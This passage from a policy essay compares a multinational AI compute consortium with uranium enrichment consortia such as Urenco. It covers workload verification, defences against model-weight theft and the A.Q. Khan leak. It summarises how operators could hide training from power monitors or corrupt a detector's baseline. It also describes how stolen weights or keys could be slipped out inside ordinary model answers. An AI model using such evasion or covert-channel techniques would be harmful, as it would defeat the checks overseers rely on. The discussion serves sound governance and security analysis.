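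((e_max − e_min) × declared work + overhead) / e_hidden,

where e_max and e_min are the most and least energy that one operation of the declared work might take, overhead is the uncertainty about idling, cooling and the like, and e_hidden is the least energy that one hidden operation could take. The hidden work must also fit into whatever machine time the declared work leaves free.

Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips put the upper limit on work hidden from a power meter at 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A power meter alone therefore rules out almost nothing. One schedule constructed in the study would hide at least 0.41 of capacity. The upper limit fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work.

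Uranium is easier to account for than computation because enrichment neither creates nor destroys atoms, and inspectors can count U-235 wherever it goes. The energy a calculation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator chooses. Even if the 0.059 limit held for a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, the operator could hide the work of 5,900 of them. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those chips would reach Belfield's figure for GPT-4's training compute in about 40 days.

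Re-running work may not reproduce the original results, because chips often round numbers or add them up in slightly different orders. Baker and colleagues suggest using whole-number arithmetic and fixing every random choice to make the results repeat exactly. The owners would also need a second, smaller cluster that all of them trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes as hard to achieve between rival states.

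Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the wiring. Builders could put the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links would carry text answers but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange in a big training run. This would make the cluster more like an enrichment plant, because the host would have to rewire it before training a frontier model. But it wouldn't prevent fine-tuning. Rahman and Tajdari trained models with up to 70 billion weights on machines with no more than eight data-centre chips.

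A consortium does have one advantage. Much of this research is about outsiders trying to inspect a cluster that belongs to someone else, possibly a hostile state, whereas joint owners could fit the sensors while they build the cluster and put their own engineers on the staff, as Urenco's partners do.

### Approving jobs instead of forbidding them

The owners could agree on a list of permitted jobs and treat everything else as a violation, instead of defining forbidden uses. Nuclear inspections already work similarly. The operator of an enrichment plant declares its design and maximum enrichment level, and has to explain any departure.

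Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one H200 chip. The permitted work was a small language model answering requests, plus periods when the chip sat idle. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of this work. It still flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. When training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

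The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave out a permitted job, they soon notice, because the detector usually raises an alarm whenever that job runs. If the operator runs some training during the recording, the detector can fail without their noticing. In one test, adding 18 windows of training to 340 legitimate ones completely hid the run that most resembled permitted work. Co-owners could supervise the recording together, which is another point in favour of a consortium. They would have to record on several days, because a detector based on a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days. Kimpson also used only one small model, and did not test the diluted low-rank fine-tuning that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest.

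An alarm from this detector means only that the chip is doing something that isn't on the list. The detector was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during harmless non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

A list of permitted uses would suit training runs well. They are large, rare and planned months ahead, so the owners could examine each run's code and data before it starts. The list would also help with private fine-tuning, since the owners could refuse any job unless the member agrees to show them the data or let them test the finished model. Members with military or commercial secrets would dislike that condition, and some might do their fine-tuning elsewhere.

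For everyday use of a finished model, the list leaves most of the problem unsolved. An entry such as "answer questions from approved users" covers both the defender and the attacker, so the detector would classify both as permitted. The owners could write narrower entries, such as allowing vulnerability research only on software that the user owns or has permission to test, and health analytics only on records without names. Inspectors could check these conditions at least in part, which they could not do with a ban on "repression". But each restriction also excludes some legitimate uses. For example, a security researcher who finds and reports flaws in other companies' products would need an exception.

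Urenco's Joint Committee can consider each technology transfer before it goes ahead. A cluster that serves the public in nine countries might answer millions of requests a day, so its owners could only approve them in bulk.

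## Trained models can be copied; enriched uranium cannot

Sensors and lists of permitted jobs work only on chips that the joint owners can monitor. A member that obtained a copy of the model's weights could run the model on its own chips without the other owners' approval. The joint cluster would look the same, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

If someone takes 10 kg of uranium from a plant, a good scale will show that it is missing. Uranium also gets used up. A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, and a bomb uses its material once. A trained model can answer a billion questions without its weights changing.

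### Counting uranium and counting weights

A material balance relies on the conservation of uranium. Reactors create and destroy some nuclear material, but the IAEA's safeguards glossary has standard ledger entries for both, so inspectors can still calculate the balance.

The IAEA expects an enrichment plant to account for its uranium with a standard error of about 0.2 per cent. For a plant that takes in 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing about 7,000 kg of U-235, the error is about 14 kg. The IAEA treats 25 kg of U-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Someone stealing uranium gradually could therefore hide a worrying amount within the measurement error, although it would still need a lot of enriching. For separate items, such as fuel rods, the IAEA expects the count to match the records exactly, and inspectors investigate any discrepancy.

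Joint owners could count AI chips the way inspectors count fuel rods, since a stolen chip leaves an empty slot. Counting copies of a model's weights is much less useful. If the owners record four copies on the cluster and find all four intact every three months, they know that nobody has deleted or altered those copies, but they wouldn't detect a fifth copy that someone had made and sent abroad.

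Copying also makes disputes harder to end. The IAEA considers a nuclear site closed down once work there has stopped for good and the nuclear material has gone, and inspectors can check both. Even a member that kept its promise to delete its copy of a model could not prove that it had no others.

Some nuclear secrets can be copied just as easily. Urenco still had its centrifuge designs after A.Q. Khan stole them. But a country with the designs must still build the centrifuges and find uranium to feed them, whereas model weights are a finished product. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two things a thief needs to use them: enough compute for inference and the model's architecture. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

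### Limiting the data that leaves

Weights do have one property that helps a guard, which is that there are so many of them. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out of the building is

time = size of the file ÷ speed of the link.

A link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would take about 13 minutes to send a one-terabyte file. If the owners capped outgoing data at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, the same file would take about 93 days. If a guard noticed the leak after a week, less than a tenth of the file would have been sent.

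Redwood Research's February 2024 blog post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early case for capping uploads. Model weights are much larger than most secrets worth stealing, such as emails or source code, so a cap might protect them even if an attacker had taken complete control of the servers that run the model. A cap is also relatively simple to enforce.

A cap on outgoing data can partly replace a material balance. The owners can't count copies, but they can measure how much data passes through a few cables, much as inspectors check the cylinders that pass through a plant's gate. But honest work has to use the same cables. One megabit a second carries about 1.8 billion words of plain text a day, which is ample for a research laboratory. If the cluster instead gave 100 million people 1,000 words each per day, it would send out about 600 gigabytes daily, and a thief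 who could use that whole allowance could remove the terabyte of weights in under two days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also treats this volume of use as the attacker's main advantage. The defender's advantages are the size of the weights and the largely predictable output of a language model.

A thief who used the whole allowance would cut off the users, and someone would notice, so the thief would do better to hide the stolen data inside ordinary answers. Inspectors can look for this by checking whether the model would really have given those answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports a test of such a check on four models. The check caught the cruder leaks quickly, but some leaks by better-informed thieves went undetected for 250 answers. Those leaks carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part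 of one).

At 0.03 bits per token, the service with 100 million users would leak about half a gigabyte a day, so leaking the terabyte would take five and a half years. Few thieves would wait that long, because the model would be ageing in the meantime. But a leak this slow could still expose a small secret, such as an encryption key. A typical key has 256 bits and would fit into about 6,400 words of answers. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt them.

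The cap also protects large models much better than small ones. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights would cross the 1-megabit link in six and a half days. Owners who wanted to protect a small, specialised model, perhaps one a member had fine-tuned for cyber attacks, would need a much tighter cap or some other control.

Limits on outgoing data help prevent theft and diversion, but they do almost nothing to prevent breakout, in which the host state openly seizes the cluster. Its soldiers could disconnect whatever device enforces the cap and carry out a terabyte of data on a pocket-sized drive.

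### How well developers protect weights

RAND sorted defences into five security levels by the attackers they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 most professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and level 4 most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers. Level 5 should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could reach level 5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

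The experts RAND consulted agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about caps on outgoing data. Supporters thought the caps would be extremely useful and place little burden on honest users, while opponents thought they would be ineffective and harmful.

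Since then, a group of engineers and security specialists called the SL5 Task Force has tried to turn level 5 into a specification. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft published in March, plan for an attacker with 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They side with the supporters of caps, and keep the weights in an isolated part of the network where hardware limits outgoing data to a rate chosen for the size of the model. The limit should still protect the weights if every other defence fails, provided the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

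Anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives under guard. This would make a transfer of weights a little more like a shipment of uranium, because the drives could be counted, although the files on them could still be copied.

The Task Force wants developers to have the option of level 5 protection by 2028 or 2029, so this level is a goal rather than current practice. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and that the makers of commercial AI chips don't design their security features to withstand physical attack. A host state could attempt such an attack because it would have physical possession of the chips.

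Developers have claimed security below level 5. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it described its security measures as a defence against non-state attackers. They included limits on outgoing traffic, which Anthropic hoped eventually to set low enough to make it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. Extra copies of a model's weights are another weakness. According to the FAR.AI talk *Security*, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, though this is becoming less common.

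In 2024, RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time. It cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. These cases are probably a poor guide to how often theft happens. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they know of. The victim may not know either, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

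An attacker may also be able to reproduce a model's abilities without copying its file, by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. Most of RAND's experts were very uncertain how feasible such attacks were. If distillation works well, a cap on outgoing data is little help, because the cap has to let the answers through. A consortium would be unusually exposed, because its members would be entitled to ask the model a great many questions.

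Joint ownership can make the weights both harder and easier to protect. Some of RAND's experts thought that no more than a few dozen people should have access to them. If nine countries each wanted access for five trusted engineers, that would already be 45 people. Each engineer might also pass secrets home, including research methods, which RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes as harder to contain than weights. But Thiergart and colleagues call for two people to approve any critical operation on the weights, and a consortium could require that the two come from different countries, which a national laboratory normally couldn't do.

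They also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without a government's help. At a joint cluster, the obvious government to ask would be the host's, but that is the one the partners most need to guard against. RAND based its levels mostly on the threat of a foreign thief working in secret, and it warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

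### What a stolen copy is worth

Some critics of the nuclear comparison think the ease of copying models is almost enough to reject it. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that export controls on nuclear technology work because bombs need scarce materials, while technical knowledge can spread without limit. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that governments can restrict who builds the most advanced models, but that stopping a model from spreading once it exists will be nearly impossible. This is convincing for models released openly. It is less convincing for a model whose weights stay on a guarded site with a cap on outgoing data, since the owners may at least be able to delay a theft.

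The thief also needs chips. A terabyte of weights would take up the memory of at least 13 of Nvidia's H100s, so in practice the thief would want two eight-chip servers. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a criminal group could generate a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, for less than $5,000. Serving the 100 million users in the earlier example could cost up to $670,000 a day. A shortage of chips would therefore limit a government trying to run its whole economy on a stolen model much more than one trying to attack a few targets.

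A stolen model also doesn't improve unless the thief can train it further, while its owners go on to build its successor. AI Frontiers points out that even a very old nuclear weapon has enormous strategic value, but an old AI model does not. This helps the consortium, because a state that wanted a lasting economic or military lead would have to keep stealing models or take over the means of producing new ones.

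For some purposes, though, an old model is good enough. A model that can find serious flaws in a hospital's software can still find them after a better model comes out, unless the hospital has fixed them. A police force that uses a model to identify people at banned meetings doesn't need the best one. Klyman and Piliero add that removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning is cheap and easy, so a thief need not accept the owners' restrictions.

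### Owning the building and owning the model

In an enrichment consortium, shared control of the plant gives the partners some control over the product, because customers keep needing more. Eurodif's members had to wait for each delivery of fuel, and Iran never received any. A joint cluster could have similar influence if it ran the model for its members and kept the weights, since a member that misused the model would lose access to it. But once a member has a copy of the weights, the other owners can refuse it the next model but can't take back the one it has.

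Owning part of the cluster is therefore different from having a say over the models trained on it. If the licences that the Oxford blueprint promises its members included the model weights, each country with a licence could use the model however it liked, whatever the shareholders later decided. A government that wanted only the current model could copy the weights instead of seizing the cluster, and so avoid a public breach.

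Copying could also protect the partners from the host. A state that seizes an enrichment plant takes the uranium in it away from everyone else. If the other owners already had copies of the weights abroad, the host could not gain sole possession of the model by seizing the cluster, and partners with enough chips could keep using it. But each extra copy could also be stolen or misused. Under MAGIC, there would presumably be as few copies as possible, to keep dangerous AI from spreading. Forethought's plan gives more reason to put copies in several countries, locked with split keys.

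## Staff who carry secrets away: A.Q. Khan and AI researchers

Encryption can protect a file of weights, but the engineers who trained the model still know how they did it. Enrichment plants have the same weakness. Running one requires knowing the centrifuge designs, which firms can make the parts, and how to keep thousands of fast-spinning machines from breaking, and an engineer can leave with much of this in his head.

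Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge secrets from Urenco's Dutch programme in the worst leak of this kind from a nuclear consortium. Pollack treats the leak as evidence against consortia in general. Whether that is fair depends on how Khan got access and who could have stopped him.

### How Khan got in

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did research for the Dutch side of Urenco, though he never worked for Urenco itself. *Part 1* (2021), by an archive researcher, summarises a British government file that contains two versions of how he got access to secrets. In one, Khan's clearance covered only "restricted" documents, and FDO gave him secret ones through a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared for secret work, but a security officer had failed to tell Urenco's Joint Committee, which had to approve anyone from outside the three partner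 countries. The officer had to retire. In both versions, Britain and Germany had no chance to refuse him access.

Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that Urenco was going to produce at Almelo. He had access to the production area, where people saw him carrying a writing pad. He also took reports home, because FDO needed English versions and he had offered his wife's help as a translator.

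For decades the Dutch government maintained that Khan had seen only outdated designs. But according to *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), a press release from the Dutch broadcaster VPRO, the government's secret 1979 inquiry concluded that he could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges, possibly including the 4M, then the most modern type. VPRO was certain that he had gathered knowledge of the 4M, because a handwritten list of his tasks includes translating 4M reports and testing welds in 4M pipework. The list is good evidence that he knew a lot about the 4M, though it doesn't prove that he had a full set of drawings. The version of the inquiry's findings that parliament received in February 1980 did not mention the 4M, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, part of an online archive.

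Nobody has established exactly what Khan took. In January 2006 the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge about them. A member objected that inspectors had since found blueprints in Iran that supposedly matched Khan's. Brinkhorst had kept the suppliers' names out of the published report on the grounds that they would serve as a shopping list.

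### The warnings and the trial

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, suspected Khan early. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo on how the state treated him, reconstructs the dates. By Veerman's account, Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman made two anonymous calls to FDO's parent company and told a director's secretary about a foreign colleague. The ministry could not determine whether he gave Khan's name.

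Also in 1975, a security official at the economics ministry had Khan taken off centrifuge work. A limited inquiry found no grounds to do more. Around the end of the year Khan went to Pakistan on holiday and stayed there.

In September 1976 Veerman described his suspicions in detail to the parent company's managers, with an officer of the Dutch security service in the room. In 1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. Veerman later told the security service that a director had suggested burning the letter because it would endanger the firm if the police got it. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch authority for whistleblowers has since found it plausible that his warnings contributed to his dismissal.

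Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave another explanation for the inaction. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he claimed that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister in 2006, knew of no source that supported this.

Donner said prosecutors had no hard evidence until 1979, when it emerged that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. They opened a case in 1981, and in November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court quashed the verdict because the summons had gone to the wrong address. Because Pakistan would not hand him over, prosecutors saw little point in a second trial and closed the case in 1986. The court's file has since disappeared, probably in a routine clear-out.

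Urenco's other owners learned of all this late. In January 1980 a British MP asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell London. According to Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament, she replied that she had made her concern very clear to the Dutch prime minister, and her energy secretary wrote to his Dutch counterpart in February. There is no sign that the partners took any stronger action.

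### From the designs to a bomb

By Khan's own account, Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978, between two and three years after he left Amsterdam. The date of its first usable weapon is less clear, but many analysts think it could have built one by the mid-1980s. In October 1990 President George H.W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and most American aid stopped. Pakistan tested its first bombs in May 1998. On these dates, Pakistan took about ten years to get from theft to weapon, and certainly no more than fifteen.

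To use the designs, Pakistan had to buy thousands of tubes of special hard steel and inverters, which supply the centrifuge motors with high-frequency current. *The Khan Affair* (US Embassy in The Hague, 1980) cites a Dutch report of 6,500 tubes, while the British file gives 6,200. Khan was able to visit the factory that made the tubes because the Dutch authorities did not yet understand what he had done. FDO came under investigation for sending him parts.

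Pakistan also lacked experience. Some skills are tacit, meaning people learn them by doing the work and can't easily write them down. In 1977 Khan asked for photographs, which suggests that his notes and memory had gaps. He used intermediaries to get more information from Urenco's staff and contractors.

In February 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1986 and 1993. Libya had bought designs and components but had too few trained engineers to make much use of them, and it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

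### Whether the consortium caused the leak

Nephew and Clawson, writing for the Washington Institute, partly blame the consortium. They argue that many consortia naturally share technology, which can help weapons spread if security is weak or the partners are unsuitable. Khan's work supports them in one respect, because a purely Dutch programme would have had no German centrifuge designs for him to translate, and probably less need for reports in English. Urenco had pooled the secrets of three countries, so a lapse at one Dutch contractor exposed German designs as well.

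But Khan came from none of the member countries, and a Dutch firm, not the consortium, hired him to work in the laboratory under Dutch rules. *Part 1* therefore holds the Netherlands largely responsible. Dutch security staff assumed that anyone with a clearance could see centrifuge documents, although officials had designed the clearances to protect state secrets in general, not to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. No one reassessed Khan after India's 1974 nuclear test, which gave him a new reason to help his country, Pakistan.

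Brinkhorst argued in mitigation that nobody saw centrifuges as a proliferation threat until the early 1970s. That is hard to reconcile with *Part 1*, which records that the United States pressed the Dutch to classify the technology in the 1960s, partly for fear that a foreigner would obtain the designs.

*A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, vd Keur and colleagues, 2004) also blames poor security, along with former teachers and colleagues who helped Khan, some of them unwittingly. Iraq got centrifuge secrets from engineers who had worked for a German contractor, so the Netherlands was not the only weak point.

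The evidence fits the second reading better. The consortium required all three governments to approve an outsider, and this rule might have kept Khan out if the Dutch had followed it. But the Joint Committee knew only what each government told it, and a government embarrassed by a leak had reason to keep quiet. The consortium probably didn't cause the leak, but it failed to stop it and made it more damaging.

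### The controls that followed

Reform was slow. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) reports that the partners have shared a data-protection system, backed by their police and counter-intelligence services, since at least the mid-1990s. The system may have begun as late as twenty years after Khan left.

The larger change was to separate the people who run the plants from the people who know the technology. Since 2006 all the centrifuge know-how has belonged to the joint venture with Areva, the Enrichment Technology Company. Urenco's plants in Europe are now in principle black boxes, even to the companies that operate them. The people still allowed to see inside include some of the workers who build the centrifuges and regulators who check that the plants are safe. A committee of the three Urenco governments and France oversees the secrets, and shareholders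 have no seat on it.

Governments also made it harder to buy the parts. Suppliers of nuclear equipment coordinate their export rules, and since 1994 the European Union has had a common regulation on dual-use goods. Under a "catch-all" rule, officials can demand a licence even for a product that isn't on any control list. By 2006, Brinkhorst said, hardly anyone still tried to buy the most advanced dual-use equipment in the West. He thought knowledge was much harder to control once it was in someone's head. A general ban on passing it on would also cover useful research, such as work on animal diseases.

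So the more reliable protection after Khan was to control the things that an engineer with stolen knowledge would have to buy.

### Engineers who leave AI companies

An AI company's know-how includes its training recipes, its records of failed experiments, and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took secrets about that engineering. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. He had founded a company in China in 2023, and prosecutors said its documents showed plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform (Business Today, 2026).

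The judge, Vince Chhabria, later set aside the espionage counts because he found no proof that Ding knew or intended, at the relevant time, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and restitution of nearly $190,000, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

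The Dutch had the same difficulty with Khan. Kernenergie in Nederland quotes the public version of their report, which said investigators could not prove beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on. By then Pakistan was already building its plant.

Most knowledge probably moves between AI companies without any theft. Several senior staff left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired a group of OpenAI's researchers for a new laboratory and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist. California, where many of these companies are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. Companies can sue over stolen files, but a court can't make a researcher forget which experiments failed. Elon Musk's xAI sued in August 2025, accusing a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying secrets before he left for OpenAI, though an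 employer's allegation is much weaker evidence than a jury's verdict.

Rivals have a large incentive to hire such people. If a leading training run in 2028 costs what Abecassis and colleagues project, a method that cut the computing by 30 per cent would save a rival about $2 billion on a single run. A researcher might be able to explain such a method in an afternoon.

Methods also spread without anyone changing jobs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the details of its training secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. DeepSeek may well have developed the method independently, in which case perfect staff vetting at OpenAI would not have delayed R1.

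AI researchers can probably use a secret much sooner after learning it than Khan could. Khan needed two or three years to enrich any uranium, because he had to find suppliers and train people. A researcher who joins a company with its own cluster and experienced staff can try an idea within days. Libya's experience with centrifuges suggests that the idea would be much less useful to a country without such a company.

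### Vetting, compartments and time off

A joint cluster could let every owner object to each hire, as Urenco should have done with Khan. That would shrink the pool of talent. If each of nine governments turned down 5 per cent of candidates, and their objections were unrelated, only 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent, would get through. Members might limit their veto to outsiders and trust each other's checks on their own citizens, but Khan's case shows that they would then depend on the least careful member.

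Vetting by nationality is simpler but excludes more people whom a project needs. In the 2006 debate a Dutch MP proposed keeping students from countries such as Iran and North Korea out of nuclear courses. Brinkhorst objected that a general rule would exclude Indians, whom the Netherlands needed. Leading AI laboratories depend heavily on researchers born abroad, many of them in China. A nationality rule would make no sense under the MAGIC plan, which might include China from the start.

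Dividing secrets among staff would transfer better to AI clusters. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If 50 people know it, the chance is about 5 per cent. Dividing 1,000 staff into 20 groups that each know a different twentieth of the secrets doesn't make a leak somewhere any less likely, but it limits what each leak would give away to that twentieth.

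The technicians who replace chips and run the cooling at a joint cluster don't need to know how the model was trained, just as Urenco's operators don't need centrifuge drawings. Researchers are harder to separate because they make progress partly by comparing one another's results. Some jobs also require access to several teams' work. Khan learned about designs outside his own speciality because he was translating. A cluster with staff from nine countries would need translators too, or engineers to maintain the shared code, who would see a similar range of work.

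For staff who leave, the most useful measure is probably a paid break before they join a competitor. Rivals may find the same AI method within months, so much of what a person knows could stop being useful to a competitor during a year's break. The same break would do almost nothing to protect centrifuge designs, which stay valuable for decades. The owners would have to write the break into the treaty or choose a site where courts would enforce it.

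None of these safeguards works well against the members themselves. The countries in the Oxford blueprint would expect their engineers to come home with new skills, so a mixed staff gives each member a legitimate way to acquire know-how that it could use in a national project. Eurodif's model would prevent this, but only by favouring the host country.

A mixed staff can help warnings get through. Veerman reported to his employer, which had a contract to protect, and to the security service of a government that wanted to avoid embarrassment. He had no official route to the British or the Germans. A joint cluster could let any employee report directly to security officers from several member states, so that no single government could bury the report. The treaty could also require each member to prosecute or extradite any citizen who takes secrets. A member that had asked its engineer to take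 them would probably do neither, but its refusal would at least show the other owners where the secrets had gone.

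## Scarce enrichment, abundant computing power

An engineer who leaves an enrichment company with its secrets still has to buy steel tubes and inverters, while a researcher who leaves an AI company with a training method mainly needs computing power. If any country can buy or rent enough computing power, the owners of a joint cluster have little leverage over anyone.

Economists call a good excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. A toll road is excludable, and the beam of a lighthouse isn't. A consortium that owns something excludable can threaten to expel a member that breaks the rules, or refuse to serve an outsider. The threat is worth roughly

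leverage = value of access − value of the best alternative.

A member that could get nine-tenths of the same benefit from another supplier would lose only the remaining tenth if it were expelled. Countries have different alternatives, so a consortium can have a lot of leverage over one member and none over another.

### What was scarce about enrichment

The world had more enrichment capacity than it needed, so Urenco's strength did not come from a shortage of enriched uranium. The IAEA group estimated world capacity at 50 million SWU a year and 2004 demand at about 38 million, and it expected the surplus to last another ten years. Within two years, one Finnish power station had bought enrichment from three companies and uranium from mines in seven countries. A customer that Urenco turned away could have gone to Russia, which had a capacity of about 20 million SWU a year.

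A country could easily buy enrichment services, but the ability to build a plant was much scarcer. The group counted only 13 countries with enrichment plants. Of the seven enrichment methods it described, only gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge were commercially mature, and the owners of both kept the important parts secret.

This combination suited the consortia's governments. A country gave up little by agreeing not to build its own plant, because it could buy fuel on a competitive market and building a plant would have taken years of difficult engineering. The group considered making this a formal bargain, in which the IAEA would guarantee enrichment to states that gave up building plants and accepted wider inspections.

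Guarding enrichment technology could not rule out a small secret plant. The group thought that most industrialised countries could build one the size of a conference room if they didn't care about the cost. Producing the IAEA's significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU), at about 200 SWU per kilogram. That is about a ten-thousandth of the world's annual enrichment capacity in 2004. Pakistan built such a plant even though secrecy and export controls made it slower to build and easier to notice.

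### Who has the computing power

In their November 2025 Oxford blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. They took these shares from a May 2025 dataset of known clusters by the research organisation Epoch AI.

Newer figures change the Chinese share more than the American one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, puts the EU's share in 2025 at under 5 per cent. It estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one Amazon cluster in Indiana.

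Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings alone at the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total. The blueprint's chip counts for the G7 countries and China come to only about 1.4 million, so they must cover a small part of what exists, though its percentages look about right.

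The same count puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, but it leaves out smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. If China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, and Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones is right, China's share was about 9 per cent.

A European consortium would start far behind America's largest technology companies. The Centre for Future Generations proposed a budget of €30 to 35 billion over three years, or about $12 to 13 billion a year at $1.15 to the euro. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at some $670 billion, more than fifty times the consortium's annual budget.

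The comparison is a little unfair, because those companies build for millions of customers and a consortium might only want to train a few models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. The Centre's €25 billion for data centres would more than cover the $20.6 billion that the Oxford blueprint projects for a leading cluster in 2028.

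But the owners would have to keep buying chips to maintain their share of the world's AI compute, which has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI (2026). If that continued, a cluster with 1 per cent of the world's compute would have 0.3 per cent a year later unless it expanded. In 2005 the IAEA group expected demand for enrichment to grow by less than 1 per cent a year, so an enrichment consortium could keep its market share with much less new investment.

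Governments also build slowly. The Oxford blueprint relies on five European "gigafactories", each with over 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that no construction had begun, more than a year after the announcement. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December.

A member expelled from a joint cluster could therefore rent chips from an American company or download an open-weight model. The Oxford blueprint found that some open models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months in certain abilities, though it puts the usual gap at more than six months. Expulsion would be a mild punishment for a country that wanted a model for hospitals or schools. It would matter more to the country's defence ministry, which might not want to depend on foreign suppliers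 or on licences that forbid military use. The threat would matter least to the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute on its soil. In the Forethought plan, the United States is also the largest shareholder and the member with the most power to abuse the project.

### Whether anyone can control the supply of chips

A June 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers makes a strong case against controlling AI through its inputs. It treats chips as AI's nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, but gives several reasons the comparison falls short. Smugglers were already getting advanced chips into China. The few companies that dominate the supply chain hold only a temporary lead, because controls give China more reason to develop substitutes. Expertise slightly behind the frontier is spreading quickly, and better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. The commentary argues that an export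 cartel works only if its members control something others can't get without them, so AI controls can at best buy time.

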